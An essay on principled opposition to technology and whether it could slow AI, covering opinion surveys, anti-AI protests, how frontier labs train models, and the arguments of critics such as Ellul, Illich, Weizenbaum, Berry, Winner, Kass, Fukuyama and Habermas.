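# Principled opposition to transformative technology, and whether it could slow or stop AI

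## What counts as opposing a technology, and what would count as slowing it?

Principled opposition to a technology is the view that people should refuse it because of what it is or what it does to them, even if it works as intended. Prudential opposition is the view that they should refuse or delay it because it is too dangerous, at least for now. Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads medical scans. A patient with a principled objection would refuse it even if it never missed a tumour, because she thinks doctors owe a frightened person their own attention. A patient with a prudential objection refuses it because it misses tumours, and would accept it if it stopped missing them.

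Critics have raised objections of both kinds against factory machines, nuclear power and genetic engineering, and they now raise them against artificial intelligence (AI). Whether the critics are right does not determine whether they can slow or stop the technology.

In practice, it is hard to tell principled refusal from worry about mistakes. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans to imagine an AI tool proven more accurate than a person at reading scans. 81% wanted both a human and the AI to read them, 14% wanted only a human and 3% wanted only the AI. The 14% may object on principle, or they may doubt the proof and still worry about mistakes. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, attributed the wish for a human to a lack of trust in AI, which fits the second explanation.

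### Principle, danger and interest

People also oppose a technology because it threatens something of theirs, such as an income, a water supply or a quiet street. The Miami Herald describes Jack Gardner, an Idaho musician who started a local group to call for AI legislation after discovering that AI had made songs with copyrighted music. It also describes Bart and Amy Snyder, Indiana farmers who campaigned to unseat three county officials over a data centre planned 300 yards from their home. They feared that it would drain the local aquifers. Such interests may be entirely legitimate, but they can be settled in ways that other objections can't. Payment might satisfy the musician, and another site might satisfy the farmers. Someone who objects to the danger would need proof of safety, and no improvement to the technology would satisfy someone who objects on principle.

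Principled critics can still care about consequences. Someone who thinks that robot carers would leave old people lonely is objecting to a consequence of robots working well rather than failing. Surveys tend to miss this distinction. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, De Mello and colleagues asked Americans about four uses of AI: art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Most respondents did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said they would keep their view even if it proved beneficial. The researchers conclude that the opposition comes from moral intuition and that the reasoning is added afterwards. In a summary on the blog Marginal Revolution, *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), they suggest that an opponent who offers several reasons in turn is probably feeling and not thinking. The survey answers do not support so strong a conclusion,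 because a person who has thought for years about slavery will also say that no profit could justify it. The question can also fail to identify a principled critic, since someone who believes that AI harms people by working well might truthfully answer that real proof of benefit would change her mind.

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard had 2,357 US adults rate occupations from a list of 940, once for AI as it stood and once for an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than a person. Public support for automation rose from 30% of occupations with existing AI to 58% with the imagined AI, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. A good part of the resistance therefore came from doubts about performance. Opposition to automating the work of clergy, childcare workers and therapists did not change. De Mello and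 colleagues found a broader pattern, with a single moral attitude underlying responses to all four uses of AI they studied. Both findings could be true if a minority objects to AI in general and most other people object to it only in a few jobs.

There is some sign of such a minority. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26.5% of Americans agreed at least somewhat that creating AI is wrong regardless of its potential benefits, while 49.5% disagreed. Genetic modification has met similar opposition. *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?* cites a 2016 study in which 45% of an American sample opposed it under any conditions. In *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, but this figure is easy to misread.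 Some of them may object on principle, while others may think that no one could make such a system safe, which is a judgement about danger.

Movements seldom divide according to their members' reasons for objecting. On 28 February 2026 several hundred people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Maxime Fournes, who heads the campaign group PauseAI Global, told them that they had come with different concerns, which he listed as "safety, ethics, labor, democracy, art, human dignity". Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* describes some of the marchers. One woman, there with fellow authors and illustrators of picture books, complained that AI was scraping their work and replacing them, an objection about both theft and livelihood. Her friend feared for human creativity in general. A man with a degree in computational intelligence was worried about extinction.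 A coalition this broad attracts more people, but a concession that satisfies some of them, such as payment for artists, may give the others nothing.

The man who feared extinction added that he was "not a luddite". The name belonged to English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and people now use it, like "anti-technology", mostly as an insult. Langdon Winner, a scholar of technology and politics, complained in 1986 that critics of technology were all tarred with "the same idiot brush", in a passage reprinted in the Tow Center's *Technology Criticism and Notions of Progress*. Velislava Hillman and Nick Couldry, writing for ZNetwork, object to a newer label, "anti-tech extremism". It groups a novelist who sues over copyright with a town that is short of water, and officials and companies can then dismiss both without answering either complaint. Most serious critics of automation,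 human enhancement or AI accept many technologies. One marcher, describing the London protest in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), says she relies on technology for her job.

### What opponents try to stop, and how companies make AI

Opponents can aim at research (finding out how a technology might work), development (building a particular system), deployment (selling it or putting it to work) or personal use. The London marchers had different aims. PauseAI (2026) demanded that the heads of AI companies publicly back a pause in the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at the time. A musician at the march preferred a licensing scheme that would permit only legitimate uses. Other people simply avoid the products. De Mello and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation rise in a person's moral objection to AI predicted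 a 42% drop in use.

A new drug goes through the stages roughly in order, and a regulator can block it after it is developed but before it is sold. In AI the stages overlap because of how companies build it.

A few companies make frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the top developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Their researchers test methods in many experiments, then carry out a long training run, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts its training data well. They then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Running the finished model for users, called inference, also takes computing power. All of this happens on specialised chips in data centres, which Epoch AI defines as one or more neighbouring buildings with a common owner or operator and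 hardware made for AI. The largest that Epoch AI tracks is Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the site's computing hardware at about 1,037 megawatts as of November 2026. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

The developers use this computing power, or compute, for research, training and inference. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development and half for inference in 2025, and in 2024 most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A ban on very large training runs would therefore leave much research untouched. A ban on releasing new models might free some chips for building the next model, though it would also reduce the income that pays for the chips.

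AI systems also do part of the research themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing inference code. OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that the company is delegating a growing share of development to AI, and says that no system can yet design its own successor unaided.

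A company can keep a model from the public and still use it to help build the next one, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to block deployment. OpenAI's researchers evidently value such help. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 preferred the newest in-house model to a mid-career human engineer working with a model from 2024, as the news site Infobae reports in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad…* (2026).

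### What would count as slowing it

Successful opposition can have several outcomes, which differ a good deal in how they affect a technology's pace worldwide.

| Outcome | An example from AI | Effect on the worldwide pace |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent abandonment | Nobody ever builds AI that far exceeds the best humans | Ends that line of development |
| Delay | A system due in 2028 arrives in 2033 | Five years, if no one else gets there sooner |
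| Removal to another country | A developer puts its data centre abroad | Little, unless the new site is slower or dearer |
| Narrower use | Hospitals adopt a system and courts refuse it | Indirect, through lost income |
| Safer design | A developer adds controls it would have left out | Small, unless the safety work takes long |

Abandoning a technology and delaying it can look identical for years. In October 2025 a large group of public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The ban would stand until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support, as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports. It would amount to a ten-year delay if scientists and the public came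 round after ten years, but would be permanent if they never did. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, counts such conditional halts as slowing, along with a fall in funding and a shift of researchers towards less risky work.

She also objects to treating a temporary delay as no delay at all. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives an economic argument that supports her. In its model, people learn about a technology both by taking it further and by waiting. Taking it further is risky because they cannot undo it, while waiting postpones benefits they want soon. Holding back today lets them still stop later if they learn in the meantime that the technology is too dangerous. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open "option value", and it depends on somebody learning something during the wait.

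### Slower than what?

Suppose a company plans to release a system in January 2028, protesters campaign against it, and it comes out in January 2030. The visible delay is two years. But if a shortage of chips would have delayed the system until July 2029 anyway, the protesters caused only six months of that delay. Those six months are their counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them, and they matter more than the visible delay. Protesters can also delay a company for a long time without delaying the technology, if a rival releases an equivalent system on the original date.

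To judge whether protest slowed a technology, historians and social scientists have to infer what would have happened without it, and they can easily get this wrong. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. As Grace recounts, nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though there was no campaign against penicillin. If there had been one, people would probably have attributed the eleven-year delay to it.

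Companies drop AI projects for many reasons. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, reviewed academic papers, journalism and industry reports and sorted the reasons into six groups: ethical concerns, feedback or resistance from stakeholders, technical problems during development, organisational matters such as changed priorities, shortages of money or skill, and legal concerns. They then examined real cases from a database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners, and found that the motives were often unrelated to ethics. So when a firm cancels a product that drew protests, the protests may not have been a cause.

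It is just as possible to overlook the effect of opposition. Protesters can make a project more expensive or alarm a company's lawyers, and the managers who cancel it will then give cost or liability as the reason. Sometimes managers foresee trouble and never start, which may leave no public trace. Chappidi and Singh call a decision not to build a proposed system "non-development", and reserve "abandonment" for stopping work on a system or ceasing to use it.

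Another difficulty with AI is that no single measure of speed is enough. Researchers can count chips, megawatts, test scores or the share of tasks that agents finish alone, and opponents might hold down one of these while the others keep rising. A town that refuses a data centre reduces the planned megawatts but may not affect the next model. Each measure can also mislead. According to Infobae, OpenAI cautioned that its agents' improvement since March may partly reflect a change in which tasks researchers give them. With measures this rough, a slowdown of a few months would be very hard to detect and about as hard to rule out.

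## Why do some critics reject automation even when it works?

Many of the arguments against automation that works come from five twentieth-century writers: Jacques Ellul, a French law professor and sociologist; Ivan Illich, who trained as a Catholic priest and ran a study centre in Mexico; Joseph Weizenbaum, who taught computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Wendell Berry, who wrote essays on a farm in Kentucky; and Langdon Winner, a political theorist.

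To compare them, suppose a housing court buys a program that reads the papers in an eviction case and writes the judgment, which a judge then signs. Tenants and landlords wait days for a decision instead of months, and appeal courts overturn fewer of the program's judgments than of the judges' own. Prudential critics would have few grounds for opposing this program.

There may even be a principled case for using the program. In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges* (1977), the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato thought the most important question in jurisprudence was whether there can be a rule of law rather than a rule of persons. He proposed to test this by asking whether a computer could do a judge's job. He observed that judges are very good at rationalising their results. If the law does settle a case, a tenant might prefer that the outcome not depend on which judge is sitting that day.

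### When the method chooses the purpose

Ellul published his main book on the subject in 1954, and it appeared in English as *The Technological Society*. He used "technique" to mean any method people adopt because it is the most efficient one available, so the term covers bookkeeping, advertising and police procedure as well as machines.

1. In almost every field, people can measure some methods as more efficient than others.
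2. Once they have done so, they treat the most efficient method as the only reasonable one, and anyone who prefers another must defend it on grounds of efficiency.
3. Purposes that nobody can measure then drop out of the decision, and the method starts to determine what people aim at.
4. A society that works like this has lost the freedom to choose its ends, however good its methods are.

The housing court exists to do justice, which is hard to measure, so its managers count waiting times and successful appeals. The program does better than judges on both measures. A judge who wants to spend a morning hearing about a tenant's illness now has to explain the backlog. In time, lawyers write their papers to suit the program, and legislators draft housing law that it can apply. The court comes to operate as if its purpose were to be quick and consistent, though no one ever decided that it should.

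The second premise is the doubtful one, because people keep inefficient methods that they value. Several countries still have juries, although they are slow and expensive. Ellul could answer that such exceptions are under constant pressure. In December 2025, for example, the British government proposed ending jury trials for many offences in England and Wales to cut a backlog of cases. But people resisted the proposal on grounds other than efficiency, which they could not have done if his premise held without exception. Ellul's complaint about ends does not depend on his separate claim that nothing could stop technique.

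*Tools for Conviviality* (Illich, 1973) offers something closer to a test, based on two "watersheds" that Illich thought institutions pass. Medicine passed the first around 1913, when a patient with a standard disease first had a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a trained doctor. Clean water, soap, aspirin and insulin brought large gains, often through simple means that people could use themselves. Illich argued that by the second watershed, in the mid-1950s, doctors controlled what counted as illness, families had lost the care of their own sick and dying, and much money went on repairing damage that treatment had caused. He thought transport followed the same course. Cars created more distance than they helped people cross, until society spent more time on traffic than it saved.

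Illich argued that past a certain scale, a tool defeats the purpose people built it for and takes away their ability to manage without it. He thought new owners would not help, because no form of management can make such a tool serve a social purpose. He concluded that societies should agree politically on upper limits for their tools. He called a society that did this "convivial", meaning its members would use tools to do their own work instead of consuming what large institutions produce.

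On this account, the housing court would pass the first watershed when it cleared its backlog. It would approach the second if judgments became so cheap that landlords filed a case over every late payment, and if people who used to settle these disputes in person forgot how.

Medicine is a poor example of the second watershed, because life expectancy in the United States rose from about 70 years in 1955 to nearly 79 in 2019. Illich did write that society has no quantitative standard for adding up loneliness, illusion and prolonged suffering, which is a partial reply. That may be true, but without such a standard nobody can tell when a tool has passed the second watershed. His claim about cars is easier to take seriously because people can count hours spent in traffic.

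### Tasks that computers ought not to have

In the 1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning a person's typed sentences back into questions. It disturbed him how quickly people confided in it. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, including judging. In the central passage, quoted in David M. Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023), Weizenbaum accepts that computers can make judicial decisions and may sometimes get them right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

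In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan (1976) reduced Weizenbaum's argument to two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever language cannot describe. The conclusion is that it is wrong to give computers work that requires understanding and empathy. This version of the argument depends on a prediction about what computers can never do, so a sufficiently good computer would refute it.

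Weizenbaum's own position was harder to refute. John McCarthy, the Stanford researcher who had named the field of artificial intelligence, attacked Weizenbaum's book. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed out that he had set no limit on how intelligent a computer could become. He argued that a computer learns about the world through different experiences from a person's, so its intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs.

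1. Some decisions about people call for an understanding that comes from living a human life.
2. A computer has not lived one, however intelligent it is.
3. People who submit to its decisions in these matters will come to see themselves as objects.
4. Nobody should give it such decisions, even if the results are good.

Weizenbaum explained the third premise by describing surgeons, who have to keep some psychological distance to cut into a living body. After years of this, he wrote, many surgeons see everyone as an object, including themselves. He feared that therapy by computer would teach patients to see themselves the same way.

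McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, disputed the first premise, pointing out that people who are deaf and blind have unusual experience but still come to see the world much as everyone else does. He also asked why a psychiatric program would be immoral if its makers tested it for efficacy and side effects, as they would a medicine. Weizenbaum had said that lobotomy also "cures" people, while doing them terrible harm. McCarthy answered that lobotomy does not cure them, because it destroys part of their personality. On this view, tests of a psychiatric program should count any harm to the patient.

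This is a good answer as far as patients are concerned. But Weizenbaum also worried that machine therapy would change a whole culture's idea of a human being. No clinical trial could detect that change, because the untreated patients live in the same culture as the treated ones. He gave little evidence that it would happen, and his third premise is a guess about psychology that might be right.

Weizenbaum also warned, in a 1972 passage that David Berry quotes, that when nobody is answerable for a machine's output, nobody has any basis for challenging it. In the housing court a judge still signs, but if she has not worked through the reasons herself, her signature means little. Buchanan thought better engineering could solve this. Programs should show their reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions, and the people in charge should understand them well enough to overrule them.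 A modern language model will give reasons for a judgment on request, but they may not be what produced it, as D'Amato suspected of the reasons judges give.

### What a new machine displaces

Wendell Berry refused to buy a computer for his writing. In *Why I am Not Going To Buy A Computer* (1987), he explains that he wrote by hand in daylight, and his wife typed the pages on a 1956 typewriter, marking whatever she thought was wrong. He set nine standards for any new tool in his own work. It should be cheaper than the old one, be at least as small, do clearly better work and use less energy. If possible, it should run on solar energy, such as that of the body. An ordinary person with the right tools should be able to repair it. It should be for sale and repairable near home, and come from a small shop that will take it back for maintenance. It should not replace or disrupt anything good that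 already exists, including family and community relationships.

The last standard is the most important to Berry's argument. A new tool displaces people as well as the old tool, and some working relationships with those people are worth more than the improvement, so the improvement alone is not a reason to buy. Berry said he would speak more respectfully of computers when someone had used one to write better than Dante, but that he still would not buy one. Three decades later he still had none. "I don't want my life to be lived for me by a machine," he says in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Wendell Berry is still not going to buy a computer*. By his standards, the court's program does better work and may be cheaper, but no shop in town can repair it. It would also disrupt whatever was good in the old arrangement, such as having a clerk who knew which landlords had a history.

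Winner (1980) argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that introducing a machine can settle who has power over whom, much as a law does, but without a vote. His best example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. It cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, while production rose. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. The university's research had favoured large farms for decades, and the harvester continued that pattern without anyone having plotted it.

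Winner's premises are that technical arrangements distribute power, that they are very hard to change once people have spent money and formed habits around them, and that those who lose out often have no say. He concluded that people should examine a new technology early, and as carefully as they would a constitution. Sometimes they must decide whether to have it at all, but often they can choose among designs with different effects. He thought a few technologies leave no such choice, such as the atom bomb, which needs a strict chain of command under any government. In the preface to a later edition of his essay collection *The whale and the reactor*, Winner (2020) recalls that many social scientists first dismissed his question as a blunder because class struggle and elections seemed so much more urgent.

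In the housing court, he would ask who chose the past judgments the program learned from, and who can change the program. Human judges may be biased too, but a tenants' group can appeal a judge's ruling or campaign to replace her. A single update to the program could bias every eviction case in the state overnight.

The five agree that the program's accuracy is not enough to justify using it, but they would disagree about a slightly different case, in which judges go back to writing their own judgments and tenants get a free program that helps them prepare their defence. Weizenbaum's objection to machine judgment would no longer apply. Illich might well approve, since tenants could now do for themselves what they used to need a lawyer for. Winner would probably welcome the shift in power and ask who controlled the new program. Berry would want to know whether it had replaced a neighbour who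 used to help. Ellul would be the least impressed, because landlords would soon have a better program and both sides would be competing in efficiency again.

### Objections

All of these arguments rely on some idea of how people ought to live, and opponents ask who chose it. McCarthy complained that Weizenbaum wrote of "decent television" as if everyone agreed on taste, economics and the proper role of government. He also asked how a graduate student could be sure of avoiding research that Weizenbaum would call obscene. Weizenbaum had already written that people do not need experts to guide them on moral questions. Buchanan still objected that nobody knows what another person's conscience permits.

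Winner's better reply is that someone decides in any case. Engineers and large growers decided how California's farmworkers would live, and the farmworkers had no vote. Illich also wanted a political process to set limits, through temporary agreements that people would keep revising. But he thought no existing government could reorganise society in this way, "with the possible exception of China under Mao", which is a poor model of popular choice. The objection is weaker against critics who ask for a public decision than against those who rely on private conviction.

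Refusing a machine is also easier for people who are comfortable. A tenant who has waited five months for a hearing may not care whether the judgment comes from someone who has lived a human life. When *Harper's* magazine reprinted Berry's essay, one reader congratulated him on a labour-saving device called "Wife". Another, Toby Koosman, hoped that computers would free wives and servants for more meaningful work. Berry answered that his wife might like the work, and might not be doing it for nothing. He may be right, but she does not speak for herself in the exchange. Illich admitted that the change he wanted would be "violently painful" for hungry Indians and helpless New Yorkers.

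The best reply is that automation often harms the poor too, as it did the tomato pickers. There may also be an option besides the machine and nothing. Illich admired China's "barefoot doctors", lay people who took short courses and treated their fellow workers with simple tools. A city could similarly train tenants' advocates or hire more judges. This reply is weaker when the alternative is poor or unavailable, though. If the city will not pay for more judges, the tenant who refuses the program will have to wait.

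Weizenbaum thought it unfair to accuse critics of technology of idealising the past. He wrote that there was never a time before technology and that nobody can reverse history, but that people can still count what they have lost to a technology. His reply is sound, because something valuable can be lost even if not everything was better before. Illich, for example, praised the medicine of the early twentieth century and objected to what followed. But he did idealise poor countries when he wrote that everyone there has the personal attention at the deathbed that only the very rich in America could afford. He cannot have known this, and it is surely false of people who died in famines or alone in city slums.

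The hardest objection to answer is that the arguments would rule out too much. Buchanan noted that treating people as less than whole persons is sometimes good, as when voters cast anonymous ballots. Courts have similar reasons for ignoring a tenant's accent or religion. He thought that Weizenbaum's view, taken far enough, would rule out any use of computers and rank the worst human decision-maker above the best program.

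Weizenbaum's rules for research have the same weakness. According to the education writer Stephen Downes, he wanted to reject work that would disgust any civilised person, and work with irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee. The second rule would exclude almost any useful invention. Weizenbaum applied it to automatic speech recognition, which he feared governments would use to listen to telephone calls. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden later showed that the US National Security Agency was turning speech into searchable text. But speech recognition also provides captions for deaf people and lets people write who cannot use their hands.

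The critics can reply that a principle may be right about some tasks but not all. Paying for parking, for example, doesn't require being understood as a whole person. This reply defends Weizenbaum's claim about judges and therapists, provided that he gives up the general rule about side effects. It helps Ellul less, because if every efficient method is technique, then written laws and standard forms are too, and his argument also counts against the court before it adopted the program.

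### Kingsnorth and the Pope

Two works of the past two years apply these ideas to AI and reach different conclusions. Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist and former environmental campaigner who has joined the Orthodox Church, published *Against the Machine* in 2025. "The Machine" is his name for a combination of money, state power and technology that has been growing for centuries. He argues that it erodes people's ties to their past, their community, their place and their religion, and that AI is its latest product. The concept clearly draws on Ellul, but it includes so much that it gives little help in choosing between two computer programs. Kingsnorth also takes seriously the idea that some spiritual power is entering the world through AI, so readers who do not share his faith will need other reasons to refuse it.

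The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), published on 25 May, concerns "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". In it, Leo XIV calls for the disarming of AI but says that this does not mean rejecting technology. He signed the letter on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII took up the condition of industrial workers. Leo XIII accepted factories and argued about wages, hours and the right to form associations. The date suggests that Leo XIV means to treat AI in the same way.

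An institution can accept a technology in general and still object on principle to one use of it. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican doctrinal note of January 2025, welcomes AI in medicine but holds that decisions about a patient's treatment must remain with a human being. This is close to Weizenbaum's view that computers should not replace judges.

### What they propose to do

These critics' remedies differ as much as their arguments. Ellul recommended an ethics of "non-power", in which people choose not to do everything they are able to do. Weizenbaum asked scientists to refuse work their conscience forbids. Berry thought writing to politicians was worthwhile, but that his first duty was to consume less himself. Kingsnorth describes two kinds of ascetic, one who sets firm limits on the devices he uses and one who gives them up. Winner and Illich wanted public decisions, which are harder to get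 but bind people who disagree.

Alan Jacobs, an American literary scholar, thinks this tradition has had almost no effect. In *From Tech Critique to Ways of Living*, a 2021 essay in *The New Atlantis*, he groups Ellul, Illich and several others under what he calls the Standard Critique of Technology, which holds that powerful technologies come to dominate and reshape the people they should serve. Jacobs finds the critique correct but says it has been powerless to change events. He suggests that people need an attractive way of living more than another argument that they are in trouble, and he looks for one in Daoism. He may exaggerate the failure a little, since arguments can influence laws without anyone tracing the influence. But he is right that a sound argument does not by itself give anyone a reason to be the first to give up a technology.

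The Amish have a procedure for deciding whether to accept a technology. The sociologist Donald Kraybill, who studied the Amish of Pennsylvania for decades, describes it in *The Riddle of Amish Culture*. Each local church has a few dozen families and its own Ordnung, a largely unwritten set of rules. Usually a member tries something new, and the others watch how it affects the family and the neighbourhood. The ministers, who often consult ministers from nearby churches, may allow it or ask the member to give it up. Twice a year, before communion, the members meet to affirm the rules, and serious disagreement can delay communion. The church can expel and shun a baptised member who persistently breaks the rules.

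The Amish judge how a device is used rather than the device itself, so their rules can look odd to outsiders. Many may ride in a car but not own one, because owning one makes it easy to live far from their church. The Amish of Lancaster County barred telephones from the home around 1910 but later accepted shared ones in small sheds outside, where a farmer could call the vet without having a phone that could interrupt supper. In effect, the Amish apply Berry's ninth standard and have a community to enforce it. This arrangement also settles who decides, though less satisfactorily for a young woman who disagrees with the ministers, all of whom are men.

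The Amish practice of restricting technology has helped preserve their community. Their population more than doubled between 2000 and 2024, to about 400,000, largely because families are big and most of the children choose to join. The practice has done nothing to slow the spread of cars, telephones or computers elsewhere. The Amish are about one in 900 Americans, and manufacturers have never needed their business. They also depend on the society around them for hired drivers, hospitals and legal exemptions, such as the 1972 Supreme Court ruling that let them take their children out of school after the eighth grade.

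Opting out works best with a technology that affects mainly the people who use it. Berry could keep a computer out of his house, and an Amish church can keep one out of its members' homes. But a tenant in the housing court can't opt out of the program that writes her eviction judgment, even if she has never used an AI system herself.

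## Why do some critics reject human enhancement?

Human enhancement means changing the body or mind to go beyond health. Its critics worry most about germline engineering, because a child has to live with any genes her parents choose for her before she is born. Germline engineering alters eggs, sperm or embryos, so that later generations inherit the change.

The best-known arguments come from the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, the philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Michael Sandel, the environmental writer Bill McKibben, and Leon Kass, who trained as a doctor and biochemist. To compare their arguments, suppose a clinic can safely edit an embryo so that the child will have an excellent memory, at a price any family can afford. All five would still object, even though this case removes the usual worries about side effects and about the rich buying an advantage.

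### Where treatment stops

None of these critics objects to medicine, so they must distinguish treatment from enhancement. This is often easy. For example, a gene therapy that strengthens muscles is treatment for a patient with muscular dystrophy and enhancement for a healthy sprinter.

*The Case Against Perfection* (Sandel, 2004) describes a harder case, human growth hormone. Doctors first gave it to children whose bodies made too little of it. Parents of healthy short boys then asked why the cause should matter, since a boy with short parents has the same trouble at school as an equally short boy with a deficiency. By 1996, 40% of prescriptions were for unapproved uses. The US Food and Drug Administration later approved the hormone for healthy children in the shortest 1%, which for boys meant those who would otherwise stay under five feet three inches. Once healthy children qualify, it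 is hard to explain why the next-shortest boy should go without.

The distinction between therapy and enhancement also fails for memory loss in old age and for vaccines. A drug that gave a woman of 70 the memory she had at 40 would cure no disease, but it would restore something she had lost. A vaccine gives a healthy person a resistance she never had, yet almost everyone calls it medicine.

In *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas (2003) avoids some of this trouble by asking about consent instead of disease. He thinks parents may alter an embryo if they can assume the future person would agree, and that they can assume this only when preventing extreme evils that practically everyone wants to avoid. Under this rule, they could prevent a fatal illness but not add a better memory. People will still disagree about which evils are extreme enough.

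### Disgust as evidence

Kass published his best-known essay in 1997, after researchers announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell. In an expanded version, *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998), he argues that people recoil from human cloning because they perceive that it violates something they rightly value, even if they cannot yet explain how. He compares cloning to incest between a father and his consenting adult daughter. Few people could fully explain why such incest is wrong, and citing only the genetic risks would miss the point. Kass concludes that widespread horror is evidence of a real wrong, and that anyone who wants to dismiss it must justify doing so.

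In *Preventing a Brave New World*, his testimony to Congress, Kass supported a ban on cloning partly because it would give people some control over powers that threatened a "post-human" future.

The argument assumes that disgust is a reliable guide in cases like this one, but disgust has often been a terrible guide. In 1958, Gallup found that only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people. Kass's rule would have required interracial couples to prove that other people's disgust at their marriages was unfounded.

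Kass anticipates the charge. He writes that "revulsion is not an argument" and admits that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, though not always for the better. He claims wisdom for repugnance only in "crucial cases", but doesn't say how to recognise one. The charge is harder to dismiss because he also complains in the essay that feminism and the gay rights movement encourage people to see the difference between the sexes as a cultural construction. In 1972 he had warned that "babies without sex" would weaken the case for monogamous marriage. Millions of people born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) have since grown up, and hardly anyone finds them repugnant. Kass thinks the culture has coarsened, but if fading disgust only proves coarsening, nothing could show that a particular disgust was mistaken.

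His essay is more convincing where he gives reasons. Repugnance may be a good prompt to look for reasons, but it can't replace them. He argues, for example, that a cloned girl would be her mother's twin, and that people would always compare her with someone who had already lived with the same genes. A reader can weigh that argument without feeling any disgust.

### What equal rights rest on

Fukuyama's 2002 book *Our Posthuman Future* is about equality. People differ in looks, strength and intelligence, yet liberal democracies give them the same rights. In a later summary, *Transhumanism* (2004), Fukuyama attributes this to a belief that everyone shares a human essence which matters far more than the differences. The American founders left women and black people out in 1776, and it took long political fights to include them. If some people now alter the essence itself, Fukuyama asks what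 rights they will claim and what rights everyone else will keep. The 2002 book calls the essence "Factor X" and identifies it with the way abilities such as reason and language combine in a human being, rather than with any one of them.

The argument depends on the premise that equal rights require a shared human nature. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who supports enhancement, disputes this premise in *Transhumanism* (2004), a reply with the same title. He imagines a visitor from space who is conscious and capable of moral choice, and who would surely deserve rights without being human. If "essence" just means the capacity for moral choice, a child with an enhanced memory still has it.

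Bostrom is right about what enhanced people would deserve, but Fukuyama was also predicting how they would behave, and Bostrom agrees that discrimination is a real danger. Some enthusiasts for enhancement have predicted much the same. Lee Silver, a molecular biologist at Princeton, speculated in 1997 that by 2350 an enhanced tenth of society might control the economy, the media and the arts, as George Gessert recounts in a review for *Leonardo*. Such a class could threaten equality whether or not a human essence exists. Making enhancement cheap for everyone would reduce the danger, so the objection applies more to some ways of introducing enhancement than to enhancement itself.

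Fukuyama also argues that good and bad traits are linked. People who never felt jealousy would never feel love, he writes, and people without aggression couldn't defend themselves. This is a stronger reason for caution about redesigning emotions than about improving memory. A critic complains in *Fukuyama v. Fukuyama*, published in First Things, that Fukuyama has since disregarded the limits on technology he once carefully set.

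### A child and her designer

Habermas wanted an argument that people of any religion or none could accept.

1. To take responsibility for her life, a person has to see herself as its author and as everyone else's equal.
2. A girl whose parents push her towards the piano can argue with them, and as an adult she can reject what they wanted.
3. She can't argue with a wish that they built into her genes, and she can never design them in return.
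4. If she learns what they did, she may feel that someone else is co-author of her life and permanently above her.

The third premise matters most because it separates genetic design from upbringing and chance. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy objected that a girl has no influence over her genes, so it should make no difference to her whether they came from a designer or from her parents' choice of partner. Dieter Birnbacher pointed out that people conceived by IVF have grown up as equals, and doubted that anyone would resent a gift as generally useful as intelligence.

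Habermas replied that he was concerned with how the girl sees herself rather than how others treat her. He added that parents can't know whether their gift will help, since someone who can't forget may find her memory a curse. He said the same criticism applies to parents who drill a small child in tennis or music, if the effects are equally specific and irreversible.

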